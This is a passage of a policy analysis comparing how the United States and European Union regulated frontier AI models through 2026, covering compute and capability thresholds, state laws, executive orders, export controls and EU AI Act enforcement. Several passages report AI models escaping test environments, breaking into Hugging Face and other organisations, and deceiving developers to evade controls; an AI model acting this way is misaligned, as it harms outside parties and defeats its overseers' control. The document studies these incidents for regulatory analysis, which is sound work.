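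The remaining difficulty is with work that has no answer key. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are reassuring for anyone worried about automated research but awkward for regulators, because a threshold that depends on expert judgment is open to disputes that a numerical threshold avoids.

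### Can compute or loss do better?

Compute is much easier to count, but it is now a poor guide to the frontier because most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, as Kaplan also reported. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses a statement in which Anthropic clarified that those totals included the later stages of training. Some of the models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic did not say that its most capable ones used fewer. Even so, a rule that used 10²⁶ as its only trigger would have missed some models that advanced the frontier.

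According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation.

The disclosure also weakens David Sacks's objection to Anthropic's proposed compute threshold of 10²⁵. EconoTimes reports that he called it about 100 times lower than the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷. The Claude models below 10²⁶ used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The proposal also looks less self-serving because McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, given the company's belief that it trains its models more efficiently.

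A lower threshold helps only for a while. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress. The problem is worse for proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large computing clusters, as backslashN points out, because dangerous models could eventually come from clusters too small to attract attention.

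OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as an alternative in November 2026. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a different trigger, and it reverses the usual order by requiring the developer to show progress in safety before building the more capable model.

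The main weakness of a limit based on loss alone is that it can miss major advances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Those years brought reasoning models and large gains in coding, nearly all from later stages of training. Loss scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers divide text into different units and test on different data.

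Loss would have been more useful in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again. But a regulator could not have known in advance which stage of training would produce the next gains. That is a good reason to use several triggers, so that a model is examined more closely if it crosses a compute threshold, a loss limit or a capability threshold. More models would then need testing, and some harmless ones would be delayed needlessly. Relying on one measure, however, depends on developers continuing to make progress in ways that it captures.

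## The United States: from disclosure laws to government review before release

American governments began writing rules for frontier models in October 2023, the month after Anthropic published its first safety policy. Over the next three years, federal policy went from compulsory reporting to almost no requirements, and then to officials holding back individual models. The country's courts, agencies and legal traditions changed much less in that time, which suggests that administrative culture alone can't explain such quick reversals.

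### A revoked order and a vetoed bill

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order required no particular safeguard, which puts it at step 3 of the five-step scale. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for securing military supplies. A new president could therefore end the requirement without Congress, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

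California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill was a binding step 4 rule with a compute trigger, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

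Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. In his view, it would have imposed strict standards on harmless uses of large models while missing small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and it might have given the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

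His objection to size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for large companies. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure once a developer crosses the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards.

### The expert report and the state laws

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report, which sorted AI risks by the strength of the evidence, recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the government. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, but did not endorse any bill. The report drew partly on the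 history of tobacco and oil, where companies knew about dangers long before the public did.

Singer and colleagues call the resulting approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check what the companies claim. New York has since adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and so has Illinois.

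| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenues above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
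| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois legislature passed its bill in the weeks before the federal order of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill has since become law. It too combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

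SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards, so the law does not require any particular safeguard when a model reaches a dangerous capability. If a company commits in its framework to tighter security for a model that can help build biological weapons, California can fine it for breaking that commitment, but a company that commits only to a report has to produce only a report. The company may also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 is therefore at step 3, although a company can take on step 4 duties through its framework and later remove them.

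In both states, lawmakers approved a step 4 rule and a governor reduced it to step 3. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Lobbying may explain this pattern better than a general American reluctance to act on uncertain evidence. The lawmakers and governors belonged to the same culture, but an industry that loses a vote among many legislators needs to persuade only one governor.

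The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is strong when officials don't yet know which safeguards work. But it depends on disclosure producing the missing evidence, and SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out some of the most useful evidence. If someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the developer has to report it only if the event causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's database would usually injure nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. But a near miss without deception could go unreported, although the law is meant to act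 before harm occurs.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with the full set of duties, although a company publicly found to have broken its own safety promises might lose more than that in business. And a developer may release advanced models that fall below the compute threshold, as happened with the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and it does not have to report those models to California.

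The federal government became another obstacle. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and tied that process to federal grants, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

### Mythos and the June order

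Federal policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first limited access to selected partners. Officials now had to consider a private company's product that could help people protect banks and power grids or attack them.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences that does not require companies to share anything about their latest models.

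Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a capability trigger. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that level.

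A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the partners get access, which could be well before the public does, though several press accounts described this as a review before public release.

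The order's best feature is that its trigger depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them and avoids publishing a guide to useful attacks. But it prevents outside experts from checking whether the tests measure anything important or whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. Based on Jasanoff's work on how Americans test official knowledge, one would expect nearly the opposite, with published tests that rival experts could dispute.

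Its scope is also narrow, since a model that could help a novice culture a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

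The title of PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* overstates the order's similarity to the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. Biden's order required developers to hand over test results once they crossed a compute threshold, but it did not provide for officials to review a model before its release. Trump's order provides for such a review but is entirely voluntary. Both orders belong at step 3.

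Section 3(c) of the new order provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but 3(c) does not stop them from requiring one under another law, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring 3(c).

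### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two AI models, Mythos and the related Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' protections.

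The government used an "is informed" letter, in which officials notify a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such letters let the government act within days without writing a general rule. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones. The Harvard Law Review points out that this secret letter in effect withdrew a technology from the whole world. It also raises a question the courts had not settled: whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question into a model and gets an answer. If it does not, the government may have lacked the power it used.

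Anthropic could not easily have asked a court to decide whether the government had enough evidence, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. The significant-risk requirement that the benzene case imposed on workplace rules therefore has no obvious counterpart here. This action restricted a model more severely than any other American action on frontier AI, but it required the least public proof, and the government did not publish its evidence.

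Commerce later withdrew the letter. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risks that the models would reach people who should not have them. The controls may have worked as intended, giving Anthropic time and a strong reason to fix a dangerous weakness. Or the weakness may never have been serious enough to justify withdrawing the models. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the evaluation.

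### Voluntary review or licensing?

OpenAI, the next company to prepare a release, offered its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned a general launch and was limiting it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

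*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that the government now also had to approve the partners in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The detailed framework that the June order called for was ready by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A few details leaked, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download. The exemption should help small developers, but they can't rely on it without seeing its terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had largely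 left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Democratic-leaning think tank argues that the letter to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it had seen what happened to its rival. It objects mainly to the lack of limits on the president's discretion. Officials could, for instance, give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it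 to the other.

A company might comply with a request that has no legal force to avoid the risk of a longer forced withdrawal. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each day its model is off the market. Waiting 12 days for approval, as OpenAI did, means losing 12 units. If the developer releases the model immediately, it loses nothing unless officials force the model offline. If they would keep it offline for 60 days, waiting has the smaller expected loss whenever the developer thinks the chance of that exceeds 20%. Few companies would have put the chance that high before June 2026, but the letter to Anthropic made such an estimate reasonable.

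The charge of de facto licensing is therefore credible for the summer of 2026, but the evidence does not show a complete licensing system. Licensing normally requires every developer to apply and to prove safety. The public record contains one compulsory order, one delay that a company accepted at the government's request, and anonymous accounts of officials approving partner lists. It does not show how much proof officials wanted from OpenAI, or whether they would have blocked the launch if OpenAI had refused to wait. OpenAI could also have cooperated for other reasons, since it sells to the government and was publicly calling for compulsory federal testing.

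Practice that summer was close to step 5 on the five-step scale, although the written order remained at step 3. American drug regulation is also at step 5, but a drug company knows what evidence to submit, gets a decision with reasons and can challenge it in court. AI developers had none of these protections. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

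### The September accord

By September, developers had disclosed several cases of their models breaking into outside systems. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI) signed a one-page White House accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Trump, who had promised earlier that day never to stifle the technology, called the accord "morally binding".

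The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies had already taken or announced some of the promised measures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

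The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. Each is also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then. The technical controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

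These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they mostly concern hiring and planning. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report the following autumn and release a new model in the meantime without breaking any promise. The accord also lacks a trigger. It applies to six named companies whatever their models can do, so a new developer with a more dangerous model would have no obligations under it.

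### What Congress has proposed

Many members of Congress wanted to replace these informal arrangements with a statute, but none had passed by early December. The most detailed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with bipartisan support. The bill would give larger developers more duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It would also hold them to uniform national standards, intended to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

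The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", though a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. Including internal use is sensible, because a model can break into outside systems or help automate AI research without being released.

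The meaning of "imminent" could be disputed in court. In the earlier example of a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a mass-casualty attack, officials might call the risk imminent because it exists as soon as people can use the model. A developer would reply that an attack expected once in 10,000 years is not imminent. Under the developer's reading, the secretary could act against a model that was already out of control but not against one that made disaster more likely, and the bill would require more evidence than the significant-risk standard does.

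Other proposals put the government's role earlier or make it stronger.

| Proposal | What sets off the duty | What officials receive or must find | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size and having a frontier model | Audits and incident reports; a written finding for an emergency order | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Plan to release a frontier model | Model weights, at least 21 days before release | No approval required, but daily fines for failing to comply |
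| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Grounds for declaring that an emergency exists | Yes, by ordering a shutdown |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A general duty of care | Grounds for considering a model unsafe | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposal | Release of one of the most powerful models | Results of a compulsory federal test | No |

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act resembles a compulsory version of the June order. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the weights to the NSA, or face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). A year of minimum fines would cost $36.5 million, which a leading developer could afford, so the law would work only if regulators set much higher fines. Storing the weights of every frontier model in one place would also create an attractive target for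 spies. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar but milder concern about the sensitive information that companies hand over under the June order.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its value depends on how quickly officials learn of an emergency, and a shutdown order cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the Senate draft would establish a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The draft belongs at step 5 if a developer must wait for a decision before releasing a model, and at step 2 if the developer can release it until officials show that it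 is unsafe.

OpenAI proposed its own scheme on the day Trump signed the June order. The scheme included compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found several weak points, including that CAISI could not stop a release and that a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore learn little about the models and would not delay their release.

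The institute also questioned OpenAI's plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. With only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent. A private assessor could lose about a fifth of its possible customers by angering one developer, and the auditors in the FRONTIER Act and the September accord would face the same pressure. The FRONTIER Act seems designed with this risk in mind, since it would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

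### Three years of reversals

| Instrument | Trigger | Binding | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, until January 2025 | 3 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Never took effect | 4 |
| State laws, 2025–2026 | Chiefly training compute and revenue | Yes | 3, plus safeguards the company has promised |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Classified test of cyber ability | No | 3 |
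| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None; it named two models | Yes, until withdrawn | 5 |
| Review of new models, summer 2026 | Undisclosed | No | 3 as written, close to 5 in practice |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None; it covers six companies | No | 4 in content, without a trigger |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed July 2026 | Developer's size | Would be | Mostly 3, with an emergency power at 2 |

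The same president removed a step 3 duty in January 2025 and presided over a step 5 restriction in June 2026. Mythos explains the reversal better than party or administrative culture does, because the party in the White House did not change and American administrative culture cannot have changed much in 17 months. The June order dealt with the danger that had made Mythos famous, and it came less than two months after Anthropic announced the model. The December deadlines for the accord likewise concern the kind of break-in that companies had just disclosed.

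Culture may still have influenced which powers officials used. The restriction on Anthropic used export-control law, which serves national security, while the state laws that protect the general public required only disclosure. Morag-Levine's theory allows for this difference because she expects American law to resist precaution much more in ordinary regulation than in defence. But if the governors of California and New York had accepted the bills their legislatures passed, both states would have had binding step 4 rules under ordinary public-safety law, and her theory would have looked much weaker.

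## The European Union: a presumption of risk that developers can rebut

The European Union already had binding safeguards like those that governors removed from the California and New York bills. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no such duties. It sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators wanted rules for the models behind such products as well. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023, proposing codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France was home to the AI company Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties but reserve the heavier ones for the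 most capable models.

A general European preference for caution explains this history poorly. Three countries with Continental legal traditions opposed binding duties, and two of them had promising developers to protect, which is consistent with the industry explanation. The history counts less against Morag-Levine's theory, because the Act gives officials considerable authority to act on suspicion.

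### Who has to produce the evidence

The Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels. Developers of models trained with more than about 10²³ operations must meet transparency duties and have a copyright policy, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from highly advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety or the EU market.

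The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and Europe has no revenue condition. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the stricter duties in Europe but not be covered by SB 53.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training finishes. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).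 The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines do not bind the courts, but that the Commission follows them when enforcing the law.

Suppose a start-up uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in an inefficient training run and gets a model far weaker than the best competing models. The start-up could submit test results to show this. If the results were inconclusive, the Commission would reject the argument and the stricter duties would apply.

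The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters and the size of the training data among the criteria. According to the European Commission, officials may also consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

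The Commission could designate an unusually efficient model trained with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, but it would have to notice the model and show that it is a systemic risk. Above 10²⁵ operations, the developer has to show that its model is not a systemic risk.

### Moving the threshold

The law's drafters expected the 10²⁵ threshold to go out of date. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it is an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with capability tests. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, normally within three months. The duty is therefore fixed in legislation while the number can be changed through a faster procedure, an arrangement that Europe's law on modified crops lacked for decades.

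The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in late July 2026. A year earlier it covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), and the Commission's research centre was studying how to classify models in future.

Much of the academic criticism concerns what the threshold counts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys this work and points out that a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. Lowering the threshold tenfold would not catch that model, and lowering it a hundredfold would bring in many harmless ones. The most detailed defence of the threshold in Ansari's survey proposes a method for measuring and updating it, but also leaves out the computation a model uses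 when answering. Designation is the better remedy for such models, provided that officials test models below the threshold.

### Duties and powers

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four main duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply even if the tests find nothing alarming.

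The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) lists the Commission's powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or have others do so, and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer to a request for information or refusing access to the model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

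Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, officials may require a developer to reduce a risk only if their own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". That standard is step 2 on the five-step scale, the same step as the American benzene ruling. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no evidence test of its own, only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer facing a recall would surely argue that the harsher measure can't require less evidence than the milder one, and the EU's principle of proportionality would support that argument.

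### How the code's risk tiers work

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In July 2025 a group of independent experts proposed an answer in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the law, though following it is not conclusive proof.

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, it defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It estimates when its models will reach each tier and describes the safeguards that tier would require.

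The signatory then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may fail. Suppose a developer sets a tier at a 10-point improvement in how well novices plan a biological attack. Tests of its new model show an 8-point improvement, but the developer knows that they can miss 3 points of the real effect. The real improvement could therefore be 11 points, so the developer should treat the tier as reached.

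If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues development, release or use. This if-then commitment is more complete than many that companies wrote for themselves, because it obliges every signatory with a systemic-risk model to halt development as well as release.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is near. This is better than deciding case by case, but CSET's reading is somewhat optimistic, because the code lets a signatory revise its framework if it records how and why. Anthropic's changes to its own policy show that a developer may want to move a threshold just as its models approach it. The AI Office receives the unredacted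 revision within five business days of its confirmation and can object that the new tier is too lax.

Other parts of the code apply regardless of what the model can do. Signatories run quick tests at set points during development, for example after a certain amount of training compute. Before release, they send the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 covers such theft only if someone is hurt. The security duties, however, exempt any model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

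### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list, and Meta had publicly refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

He had a point about the text. The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, while the code commits them to stop if they can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, avoids that specific commitment but still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

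That July, a larger group of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Mistral still signed the code within weeks. Even a developer that wants less regulation may rather follow a known way of complying than argue with the regulator.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers just after an incident of the kind those powers were meant to address. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

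The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received them, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

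In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

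The incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the law does not apply at all to an unreleased model that hacks another company. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment.

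The developer's argument is strong if the model had never been on sale, because Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition, but weak if the company was testing a model already available in Europe. Under the code, signatories are also expected to manage risk before release, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the courts accept the developer's reading, the law would leave a gap at the stage when a powerful model exists and its safeguards are least complete.

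The AI Office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell noted that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The same problem affects the threshold, since a developer that understated its compute would avoid the presumption.

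### What the omnibus postponed

European legislators loosened other parts of the Act while these powers were taking effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026. According to the law, late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made the compliance burden "heavier than expected" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

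The main delay concerns "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and some safety equipment. Rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to 高. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features meant only for convenience or efficiency. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it.

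The omnibus did not change the compute threshold or postpone the duties for systemic-risk models. One likely reason is that the code gave model developers a way to comply before technical standards existed, while makers of high-risk systems had no equivalent. Under a separate grace period, developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Legislators also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This part of the omnibus responded to evidence of harm that was already widespread, so it would have been just as easy to justify in a country that waits for proof.

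### How precautionary the Act is

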